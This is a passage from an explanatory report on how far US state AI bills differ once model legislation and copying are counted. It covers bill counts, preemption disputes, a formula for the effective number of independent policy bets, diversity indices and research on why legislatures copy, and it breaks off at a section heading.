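# How Much US State AI Bills Differ Once Model Legislation and Copying Are Counted

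## The claim that state AI laws are separate experiments

American states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely on their own, because Congress has not passed a general AI law. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker run by the legislative monitoring firm MultiState, lists 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, with some in every state. Their subjects include chatbots, hiring software, faked images and the safety plans of large developers. Supporters of state lawmaking regard the bills as experiments the whole country can learn from, while critics see a tangle of conflicting rules. Both descriptions are accurate only if the bills differ, yet legislators often take their text from other states, companies, advocacy groups or networks of fellow lawmakers.

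The number of bills states file therefore doesn't measure how many distinct policies they are trying. If a thousand bills share a few designs, a flaw in one design can reach a dozen states at once. Both supporters and opponents of a federal law overriding the states would then be overestimating its effect, since there would be less variety to lose and less confusion to clear up.

### From bill to law

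A state bill begins when a legislator files it. A committee may hear it, rewrite it or take no action. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it. If it passes, the second chamber repeats these steps, except in Nebraska, which has a single chamber. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. MultiState estimates that, on average, fewer than 15 percent of bills become law.

Many state AI bills fail because of the legislative calendar. Most legislatures work in two-year sessions, and 44 states entered the second year of one in 2026. In 21 of those states, unfinished bills do not carry over from the first year, so sponsors had to file them again. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) points out that three of these four states considered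 many AI and privacy bills in 2025, which makes totals for 2025 and 2026 hard to compare.

Some bills are duplicates by design. A companion bill is identical to one filed in the other chamber of the same legislature, so that both chambers can work on the proposal at once. New York's law on the most advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, began as such a pair, Assembly Bill 6453 and Senate Bill 6953. A model bill is a template that a company, advocacy group, association or group of lawmakers writes for legislators in several states to introduce. Bills in different states that come from the same template or text form a bill family. Anyone who counts bill numbers counts a companion pair twice and a model bill once for every state where it is introduced.

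### How many AI bills and laws there are

The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill, and also on the date of the count. MultiState uses a broad definition that includes study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Under that definition, it counts 145 laws enacted in 2025 from the 1,208 bills. In November 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws.

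Narrower definitions produce much lower counts. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only measures likely to create direct compliance duties for private developers and for deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. It excludes criminal statutes and bills on elections, housing and public education, among other things. That left 210 bills in 42 states, and 20 of the bills had passed. A count of more than a thousand AI bills and a count of about two hundred can therefore both be correct.

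The enacted laws also vary in what they cover and require. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws for the year. Of these, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 place mandates only on public bodies, and 27 contain no mandate, in some cases because they only set up a study group. Only 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

Counts for 2026 are still partial. Legislators in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 AI bills by late March, according to National Conference figures in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The center's full-year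 count for 2025 was 159 laws in 46 states.

### States as laboratories

The best-known statement of the idea that states should try different rules is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required anyone who wanted to make and sell ice to get a license, which the state could refuse if existing sellers already met the need. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. Brandeis wrote that a single state may, if its citizens choose, "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country."

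Defenders of state AI laws still use his metaphor. Sanders and Schneier (2025) write in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that the country needs its "laboratories of democracy" to try different types of regulation. But the metaphor covers at least three separate arguments, and copying affects each differently.

One argument is that states can learn from each other by trying different rules and watching the results, so that the better rules spread. Sanders and Schneier describe the states as places to "test, iterate, compare, and contrast" approaches that could later inform federal policy. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar case in Government Technology's *Will Patchwork of State AI Laws Inhibit Innovation?* and predicts that states will borrow from one another and refine their laws as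 they learn what works. This argument depends on the laws being different and on someone examining their results before other states borrow from them.

Separate state laws are also a hedge. Nobody yet knows which AI rules are wise, and if fifty governments choose separately, one government's mistake stays inside one state. Brandeis made this point when he wrote that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country." The hedge works even if no state studies another's results, but not if the states all make the same mistake. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) come close to this argument in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, where they advise policymakers to embrace uncertainty and experiment with different approaches before settling on rules.

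Another argument for state laws is local fit, since people in different states have different needs and values, and a legislature close to them can write rules to match. Sanders and Schneier rely on this too when they call "speed and locality" the states' regulatory advantage. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue on economic grounds that local rules do better when markets differ from place to place and consumers gain more from tailored rules than firms lose from the lack of uniformity. By that test, the argument is decent for state rules on mortgage applications but weak for rules on building large general models, which developers sell in much the same form everywhere.

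### The patchwork objection

Critics of state lawmaking see the same variety as a problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, warned a House subcommittee in September 2025 about a "patchwork" of state policies that raises compliance costs, hits small companies hardest and weakens the country against China (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads*). Most concretely, he warned of dozens of different definitions of "high risk" AI, of a "consequential decision" and of what counts as a "substantial factor" in making one, along with several definitions of "artificial intelligence" itself.

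President Trump based his December executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly on the same claim, arguing that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, spoke of fifty states going in fifty different directions. Thierer's testimony quotes the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York expressing similar concerns.

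Sanders and Schneier answer that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long managed with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European rules. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, disputes the premise. Hayden found that, of 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 through 2025, only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers. That is a fair reply to anyone who counts each of a thousand bills as a separate burden. Hayden's further conclusion, that the laws express a national consensus, is less secure because it rests mainly on the states having similar concerns, and states with the same concern can impose quite different duties.

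Thierer also argues in the testimony that the laboratory ideal fails when one or two large states in effect set the rule for everyone, because companies follow the strictest standard nationwide. Thierer draws on a 1997 article in the *Cato Journal*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, in which Dan Burk made the same objection to state regulation of the internet. This argument is in tension with Thierer's first, that companies face fifty conflicting rulebooks. Both problems could exist in different areas of law, but to the extent that companies follow California's version of a given rule nationwide, they don't face fifty conflicting versions of it.

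### The federal dispute over preemption

The patchwork claim is the main argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under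 which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before any court ruled.

The order may have made state laws more alike. Trump listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centers, and Babwah Brennen found both Republican and Democratic states moving toward those subjects in 2026. Babwah Brennen is cautious about attributing the shift to the order, since both subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway. Still, if fifty legislatures adjust to the same federal threat, some of their choices will match even without copying.

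The proposals in Congress have become narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules for deployers and users and protections for minors would remain in force. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one does.

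None of this had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will hold both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws, though they could bring a federal standard. How much state laws could still differ would depend on the form of any preemption. A federal minimum would let states experiment with stricter rules, whereas a uniform rule would end experiments on the matters it covers.

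### What heavy copying would do to both arguments

The words "by definition" in Trump's order imply that fifty states must have fifty different regimes. Whether they do is a factual question that one could answer by comparing the laws. Sanders and Schneier also assume that the laws vary.

People who track the bills professionally describe both fragmentation and borrowing. In December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, complained of what Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026) calls "increasingly fragmented requirements." A year earlier, the group had explained in its *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it watches state trends because legislators "often borrow or mimic ideas and legislation from other states." Epstein Becker Green's *AI legislation 2026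 legislative wrap up* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to plan for 50 different frameworks, but also observes that smaller states are taking up health care rules that other states pioneered. Borrowing and fragmentation can coexist, although more borrowing leaves less room for fragmentation.

If much of the text in state AI laws is copied, the argument that states serve as laboratories is much weaker. Ten states with the same law can provide more reliable evidence of how that law performs, but no evidence about the alternatives. They also offer little protection against error, because any mistake in the shared text is repeated in all ten. And a law written for one state suits another only where their needs match.

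Copying also weakens the patchwork argument, because a company's costs depend more on the number of distinct rules than on the number of states. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers in the 1960s found they could live with two emissions standards, California's and the rest of the country's, "but not more." Officials in ten states might interpret identical AI laws differently, but that is a much smaller problem than ten different sets of duties. Only Thierer's complaint about dominant states would be stronger, if the copied text came from California or New York.

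Copying weakens the laboratory argument less when states borrow a law after it has produced results, which is what Coglianese hopes for. Earlier borrowing is more like several states backing the same untested idea. Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but the legislature replaced it that May. By then, several other states had considered similar laws without any results from Colorado to go on.

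Similar wording also doesn't always mean similar policy. Two bills can match almost line for line but impose different duties, because a single clause can decide whom a law covers or who can enforce it. For example, New Hampshire's 2025 chatbot bill, HB 143, originally let injured people sue. CCIA worked with legislative leaders to remove that provision, and the state attorney general enforces the law that passed. Bills with no sentence in common can also require the same thing, and identical duties can have different results if one state's attorney general enforces them and another's does not.

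## How copying reduces the number of independent bets

Each new AI law is a bet, and fifty of them are a good hedge only to the extent that they succeed or fail independently. Statisticians can use a simple calculation to find how many independent bets a set of partly related ones is equivalent to.

### The arithmetic of correlated bets

Suppose n states each adopt a policy, and one number measures each policy's result, such as its benefits to residents minus its costs. Assume the results are equally uncertain in advance, each with variance σ² (the average squared distance between a result and its expected value). The correlation between two results is 0 if a surprise in one state is no guide to the other, and 1 if both policies always beat or miss expectations by the same amount. Two laws that everyone expects to work equally well can still be independent bets, because correlation depends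 on how the results differ from expectations. Let r be the average correlation over all pairs of states.

The country as a whole gets the average of the n results. To find the variance of that average, add the variance of each result to the covariances between all the pairs, then divide by n². There are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs that contribute rσ² each on average. Therefore:

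variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For k fully independent policies the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent bets:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation r | 10 states | 50 states | Limit as states are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
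| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between states is r = 0.1, fifty states amount to about 8.5 independent bets. At r = 0.3, they amount to about 3.2. Even a correlation of 0.02, which would be very hard to detect, reduces fifty bets to about 25. At r = 0.3, going from ten states to fifty adds only about half an independent bet.

Writing the variance as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n makes the limit easier to see. The second term reflects luck particular to each state and shrinks as more states join. The first reflects whatever the policies have in common, so adding states doesn't reduce it. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the matching term for panels of experts as a "constant price" of correlation. With enough states only rσ² remains, so k approaches 1/r. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that at r = 0.1,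 a hundred repeated scientific trials and a thousand are both worth about ten independent ones.

The formula needs only the average correlation, so it also works when states fall into separate groups. If there were five bill families of ten states each, with identical results within a family and unrelated results between families, each state would be perfectly correlated with nine of the other 49. That would make r about 0.18 and k exactly five. However, the formula counts every state equally. Weighting the results by population would usually give a lower k, since a few large states would dominate the average.

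Much of the research on this problem concerns expert advice. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 among experts in medicine, economics and sports.

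Those figures describe opinions, so they can't be used as estimates of r for laws, but the reasons behind them are more relevant. Broomell and Budescu say experts agree partly because they have similar training, study the same data and hear one another's views. Legislators who rely on the same witnesses and reports could likewise make the same mistake without copying any text. Broomell and Budescu also summarize a 1978 analysis by Hogarth, who found that an extra expert is most valuable when including them lowers the group's average correlation, and that adding the most accurate expert available can be worth less. For the same reason, a state with an unusual AI law may add more to the country's hedge than another state with a somewhat better but common law.

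Nobody can yet reliably estimate r for state AI laws, because most are too new to have measurable results. The table therefore shows how much correlation would matter but doesn't estimate how much there is.

### Measuring the diversity of designs

Researchers can compare the designs of bills long before any results exist. A count of bills ignores how alike they are, much as a count of species does when ecologists measure the diversity of a forest or reef. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold (2012) objected that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species, and they proposed a family of indices that account for similarity.

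Their index of order 2, applied to bills, is:

D = 1 / (sum over i, j of p_i p_j Z_ij)

Here p_i is the share of bills that use text i, and Z_ij is the similarity of texts i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum is the expected similarity of two bills picked at random with replacement. D is an effective number because it equals the number of texts when they are all equally common and wholly different.

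If six of ten bills copy one text and the other four each have their own, a simple count gives five texts, with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the five texts have nothing in common, two random picks match only when both are the same text. The chance of that is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, so D = 1/0.40 = 2.5. The ten bills are therefore as diverse as two and a half equally common designs.

If the different texts are half alike, Z = 0.5 for each pair of them. Two random bills have different texts 60 percent of the time, so those pairs add 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to the sum. The expected similarity rises to 0.70, and D falls to about 1.4.

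The order of the index sets how much weight common texts get. In the example with five unrelated texts, the index is 5 at order 0, where it simply counts the texts, and approaches about 1.7 at very high orders, where only the most common text matters. Leinster and Cobbold advise plotting the index across the whole range of orders instead of relying on one.

Order 2 is convenient for legislation because it can be worked out from pairs of bills, without first deciding which bills count as the same text. Leinster and Cobbold make this point about microbes, which biologists struggle to sort into species. Lightly edited bills are similarly hard to sort into distinct texts. If an analyst in the example treats three of the six copies as a separate, unrelated text because of small edits, D rises from 2.5 to 4.5. If the analyst instead gives the two versions a similarity of 0.9, D is 2.6.

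Analysts still have to justify their choice of Z. Leinster and Cobbold used a similarity of 0.5 for butterflies of the same genus in an Ecuadorian rainforest, and they admit that the figure was arbitrary. When they treated all the species as unrelated, the forest canopy looked at least as diverse as the understorey, but when they included similarity, the understorey was more diverse on most settings. The diversity ranking of two sets of bills could reverse in the same way if one analyst scored wording and another scored legal duties.

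### Similar text, similar duties and similar results

If n bills each have a text of their own and every pair has the same similarity Z, then D = n / (1 + (n − 1)Z), which is the earlier formula with Z in place of r. Software can score the text of thousands of bills, whereas measuring r would take years of results. Even so, using text similarity as a stand-in for r would confuse three different things.

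Two laws are similar in text if they share passages. They are similar in duty if they require the same conduct of the same people, with the same exceptions and enforcement. They are similar in result if they change what happens by about the same amount. An index built on text measures diversity of wording, and one built on duties measures diversity of legal design. Only results bear directly on r, and even then r depends on whether the two laws' results depart from expectations together.

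Changing a single word in a law can change what it requires while leaving the text almost the same. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to French-language sentences from two Quebec statutes to change their legal force. Some edits replaced the word for "must" with the word for "may," which turns a duty into a choice. The edited sentences kept 93 percent of their words on average. Baral then tested seven similarity measures based on language models. The edits moved the scores by only 2 to 4 percent of the distance between an identical sentence and an unrelated one. One measure gave 1.00 to identical sentences, 0.98 to sentences with their legal force changed and 0.19 to unrelated ones.

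The methods were especially poor at noticing when Baral swapped "insurer" and "insured," although that edit changes who owes the duty. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another did far better, with a drop of 67 percent of the distance. Baral warns that it may have done well because its training data contain many contrasts of this kind. Baral assumed the legal effect of each edit rather than asking lawyers to rate it, but lawyers are unlikely to dispute that "must" and "may" differ in a statute.

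Measuring similarity by shared words can even score a reversal of a statement as closer to the original than a faithful restatement. People usually reverse a statement by adding or changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. In the test texts of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a study of software agents, word overlap with the original statement was about 0.72 for a reversal and about 0.06 for a full rewrite with the same meaning. Those texts were not statutes, and the gap will differ in legislation because drafters repeat set phrases. Still, a search for shared words could rank a bill with the opposite rule above one with the same rule in new language.

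This matters for AI bills because sponsors edit what they copy, and someone has to read the edits to know which are significant. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, notes that bills often borrow language "with small but sometimes significant tweaks."

Researchers can also compare the duties that laws impose directly. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) sorts 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images by the technologies they regulate. Minnesota's 2026 law mainly targets "nudification" apps and does not cover the underlying AI models, while laws in Tennessee and Arkansas cover the models too. That difference would matter to a company that builds image models, however much text the three laws share. This method is laborious because someone has to read and classify every law.

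Even laws with different wording may not be independent bets, because they can depend on the same technology. Bills on labeling AI-generated content are an example. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 legislative documents from the United States and the European Union, including bills that never became law. It found little agreement on definitions or legislative approach, and some of the bills did not define AI at all. It also found that every technical method of marking or detecting such content has important limits. If people can easily remove a watermark, all the laws that depend on that kind of watermark will fall short, regardless of their definitions.

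R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* similarly argues that chatbot laws differ in their definitions, aims and compliance rules but all wrongly treat AI as if it were only text-based chatbots. R Street campaigns against such laws, and its claim about all of them may be too broad. If the criticism is even partly right, the differences between the laws give states less protection against error than they appear to. A court ruling or a federal statute could also invalidate differently worded laws at once.

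Two nearly identical laws probably share many of the same risks, unless an edit has changed something important. Laws with no text in common may also share risks, and the only way to tell is to compare their duties and assumptions.

### When copying is a form of learning

The argument that states serve as policy laboratories depends on copying. If one state finds a rule that works, the other 49 benefit only if they adopt it. Fewer distinct designs may therefore mean that states have dropped the bad ones.

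The variance formula can account for this. If fifty states adopt untested policies with r = 0.1, the national average has about 12 percent of the variance of a single policy. If all fifty instead copy one tested law, r may be close to 1, and the country bears whatever uncertainty remains about that law. Copying is then safer if the test has removed more than about 88 percent of the original variance. States might reasonably copy on weaker evidence, because a law that did well in a trial also has a better expected result than an untested one. But they would need some reason to think that what worked in the first state will work in theirs.

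Copying can also make state experiments more informative. Suppose two states pass the same chatbot law, except that one lets injured users sue and the other leaves enforcement to the attorney general. If harm falls faster in one state, the right to sue is a plausible explanation. If the laws differed in twenty ways, any of those differences could be the reason. Correlation between the results of two laws makes them a poor hedge, but it also removes much of the noise from a comparison between them. The variance of the difference between the two results is 2σ²(1 − r), so at a correlation of r = 0.9 it is a tenth of what it would be for independent policies.

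Some frontier AI bills come close to this arrangement. According to IAPP, Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces the text that California adopted, while most of the other states' bills add provisions of their own. Two Illinois bills, for example, would also change the state's freedom of information law. But these bills are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so if two states both avoid one, researchers learn almost nothing about which law is better. They would have to compare something more frequent, such as incident reports, or the quality of companies' safety plans.

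Even with a good outcome to measure, a pair of near-identical laws makes a fair test only if both are in force and similarly enforced. The difference between the laws also can't be a result of the states having different problems, as it would be if one state allowed lawsuits because it had more chatbot injuries. Companies must behave differently in the two states, which they won't if they follow one rule nationwide. A single pair can mislead by chance, so researchers would want several.

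Copying counts as learning from results only if the results came first and legislators copied the law because of them. The second condition is harder to establish, since legislators also have political reasons to copy, but dates are much easier to check than motives. In several AI cases, lawmakers copied an idea before it had produced results. R Street lists Texas and South Carolina among the states where lawmakers took up the model of Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, which never took effect. California's 2025 requirement that large platforms label AI-generated content had not yet taken effect when Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to fix it, and by then, according to R Street, the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia.

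R Street calls the spread "contagion," which implies that it is harmful. Early copying doesn't prove that, because an untested law may turn out well. The concern about early copying also applies to policies that R Street favors. It recommends "right to compute" laws, which require the state to justify restrictions on computing. It notes that Montana has passed one and four other states are considering them, but offers no results from Montana.

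States can learn some things from another state's law before it takes effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act, he warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime," and other legislatures could see from two years of attempts to revise it which parts were hardest to defend. A state that copied the act without those parts would have learned something about drafting and the likely costs, but it would still have had no evidence on whether the act reduces discrimination.

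## Why legislatures copy and who supplies the text

A legislature might copy a law for reasons other than evidence that it works. Political scientists have studied these reasons since at least 1969, when Jack Walker ranked the American states by how early they had adopted 88 programs. Walker found that larger and richer states tended to act first, and that officials elsewhere looked to leading states in their own region. LaCombe and Bricker (2021) point out in *The Ties that Bind Us* that much of the later research assumed that policies spread because states share a border. But a map of adoptions would look much the same whether a state followed its neighbor because the neighbor's law worked, because the two compete for business, or because the same lobbyist visited both capitals.

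### Four mechanisms of diffusion

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to distinguish four reasons policies spread between governments, using smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. Learning means adopting a policy because it succeeded elsewhere. Competition means weighing how neighbors' policies will affect one's own economy. Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it, whatever the policy does. Coercion is pressure from another government, as when states raised their drinking ages because the federal government threatened to withhold highway money.

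The rules covered smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to tobacco. For each city without a rule, Shipan and Volden estimated how its odds of adopting one in a given year depended on what other governments had already done.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Change in the city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | More of the state's people live in other cities with the rule | 49 percent higher per 10 percentage points |
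| Competition | Cities within ten miles that lack the rule are large relative to this one | 33 percent lower per standard deviation |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has its own rule | 26 percent lower |
| Coercion | The state forbids local rules | 94 percent lower |

These estimates come from testing each mechanism alone. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the imitation estimate fell by more than half, because much of what had looked like imitation of a larger neighbor was learning from cities in general. Imitation also faded fastest. Two years after the larger city acted, the imitation estimate had fallen by about half, while the estimates for learning and competition had fallen by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more readily from others and were less prone to imitate.

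This test would be difficult to apply to AI laws. The table's indicator of learning measures only the opportunity to learn, because it counts the people living under a rule regardless of what the rule achieved. Shipan and Volden argue that this shortcut is acceptable because smoking rules worked and cities rarely repealed them. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to make the same argument.

The coercion estimates are also relevant to the dispute over preemption, because they suggest that a federal minimum might discourage some state AI laws, while a ban on state rules would stop nearly all of them.

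### The cost of going first

Economists also argue that states copy because they can learn from another state's experiment without running their own. Susan Rose-Ackerman developed this argument in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). She assumed that politicians want to be reelected and choose between safe policies and risky new ones. A politician whose experiment fails may lose office, while politicians in other states can wait and copy the successes with much less risk. She concluded that state and local governments will tend to take too few risks.

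Suppose a trial costs a state c, and its lesson is worth b to each of n states, including the one that ran it. The country gains if nb is greater than c, but a state that considers only its own interests will run the trial only if b is greater than c. If the trial costs $5 million and the lesson is worth $1 million to each of fifty states, no state will run it, although the country would come out $45 million ahead.

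Even if b is greater than c, every state would prefer that another went first. Suppose all n states decide at the same time and each runs the trial with the same probability. In equilibrium, a state must do equally well by testing and by waiting, which requires the chance that none of the other n − 1 states tests to equal c/b. The chance that no state at all runs the trial is then:

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

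Adding states can make it more likely that none of them runs a trial. If the trial costs half of what its lesson is worth to one state, the chance that no state runs it is 25 percent with two states and 49 percent with fifty.

Koleman Strumpf compared local and central government in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002). In Strumpf's model, governments choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one, and all of them can see the result of any trial. A central government considers the value of that lesson to everyone, whereas local governments are tempted to wait for others to try the uncertain policy first. Strumpf concluded that decentralization can produce less innovation. The temptation to wait is greatest when places are alike, because a lesson from one then applies fully to the others.

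In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model districts that choose whether to try a policy and which one to try. The districts have different preferences, and each can adopt another's successful policy, but it gains less the further that policy is from what it wants. As a group, the districts would do best by trying fairly similar policies, so that each success was useful to the others. When they decide separately, each instead moves its policy away from the others' to discourage them from waiting and copying. Callander and Harstad suggest letting districts experiment first and having the central government impose a common policy afterwards. Districts would then compete to have their own policy chosen.

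These models fit the AI cases only partly. The more than a thousand bills filed each year are not good evidence against the idea that states experiment too little, because filing a bill takes little effort and only a law in force tests a policy. The models also predict that states will wait for results, yet lawmakers in several states took up Colorado's design before it had produced any. Those lawmakers avoided the work of drafting, but their states would still have been testing an unproven policy if the design had become law. There is also little sign of the deliberate divergence that Callander and Harstad predict. One likely reason is that the models assume each state designs its own policy, while in practice outside groups offer legislators finished bills for free.

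### Staff, time and copying

A ready-made bill should appeal most to legislators who have little help writing their own. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested this with the text of nearly 400 bills that enacted 12 policies across states between 1982 and 2014. The policies included "safe haven" laws, which let parents give up a newborn without prosecution, and "stand your ground" laws on self-defense. Four of the 12 were liberal, four conservative and four moderate, and interest groups had circulated model bills for six.

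Jansa and colleagues compared each state's law with every earlier state's law on the same policy. They scored each pair from 0 to 100 using cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts, and kept each law's highest score.

Only states that adopted a policy have a text to compare, and whatever led them to adopt it may also have affected how much they copied. To account for this, Jansa and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which has two linked stages. The first estimates whether a state adopts a policy, using more than 5,700 observations, one per state, policy and year. The second estimates how closely an adopter's text follows an earlier law, correcting for the fact that adopters aren't a random group. In the first stage, states were more likely to adopt a policy if a neighbor had done so, if a model bill existed, or if their government was ideologically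 close to that of the first adopter.

The main measure in the second stage was legislative professionalism, an index of staff, session length and legislators' pay. The expected similarity score was 20.7 points lower for the most professional legislature, California's, than for the least professional, New Hampshire's. With a different index, the difference was about 14 points. The existence of a model bill raised the score by about nine points.

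Limited staffing is the most plausible cause of copying. When Jansa and colleagues tested staff money, session length and legislator pay separately, more of each went with less copying. When they tested all three together, only staff money still had a clear link, and each extra $100,000 per legislator went with a score 3.9 points lower. That result lost statistical significance in a version of the model that made weaker assumptions about the data, so they call it suggestive. Hertel-Fernandez (2016) similarly concluded from archives, interviews and statistics that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) took advantage of the fact that many state lawmakers had few policy resources. ALEC brings conservative legislators and businesses together to write model bills.

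Indiana's 2000 safe haven law scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law. Indiana had changed the age rule and added a clause to protect the identity of the person who leaves the child. Oklahoma's 2011 stand your ground law scored 88.0 against Florida's 2005 law, but Oklahoma had extended the protection to people who use deadly force at work. Careless copying can also carry over errors, as in Missouri, where the governor vetoed a bill whose sponsors had copied a citation to the wrong federal statute from an ALEC model.

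Jansa and colleagues also found that later adopters copied more, which they interpret as states gradually settling on common terms. Part of the increase may come from the method. The tenth state's law is compared with nine earlier laws and the second state's with only one, so the highest similarity score will tend to rise even if states don't copy more.

The study covers enacted laws on policies that spread from state to state, but most AI bills fail. If the same pattern holds for AI, the closest copies should appear in states with short sessions and small staffs. Those legislatures are also the least able to check whether a borrowed definition of "high risk" fits the rest of their law.

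### Party control

Legislators also copy states that their own party governs. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined when states adopted 602 policies between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they identified the states most like it in location, in population and economy, in presidential voting, and in which party controlled the government. They measured whether more of those similar states had adopted the policy than expected by chance, and how well this predicted the state's own decision. All the measures use the same scale, so the estimates are comparable.

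Location mattered about as much in the 2010s as in the 1970s, with estimates of 0.42 and 0.36. The estimate for similarity in presidential voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48 over the same period. By the 2010s, party control was the best predictor, at 0.64, for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. States with divided governments showed no tendency to follow one another.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether states under the same party adopt similar laws because their voters want similar laws. When they added voters' policy views, taken from surveys, and migration between states to the model, the estimate for party control in the last two decades fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. They also looked at states where one party had just won full control. Between 1990 and 2020, such a change raised the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward the winning party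 by about two percentage points. It had no effect on neutral policies, and no partisan effect between 1950 and 1989.

Contrary to Walker's account, DellaVigna and Kim found no evidence that larger or richer states introduce more new policies. They also found that, among policies economists had evaluated, party politics came to matter more whether or not the policies worked. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that states mainly copy what succeeds.

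These findings are largely descriptive and rest on adoption dates, which cannot distinguish copied text from text a state wrote itself. The data also end before the surge in AI bills. Still, the findings suggest that fifty states could be making only a few independent bets. If states followed party alone, in two equal blocs with identical results within each and unrelated results between them, the formula for correlated bets would give two independent bets. AI policy has not divided so neatly, since both parties turned toward child safety and data centers in 2026.

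### National networks as the real laboratories

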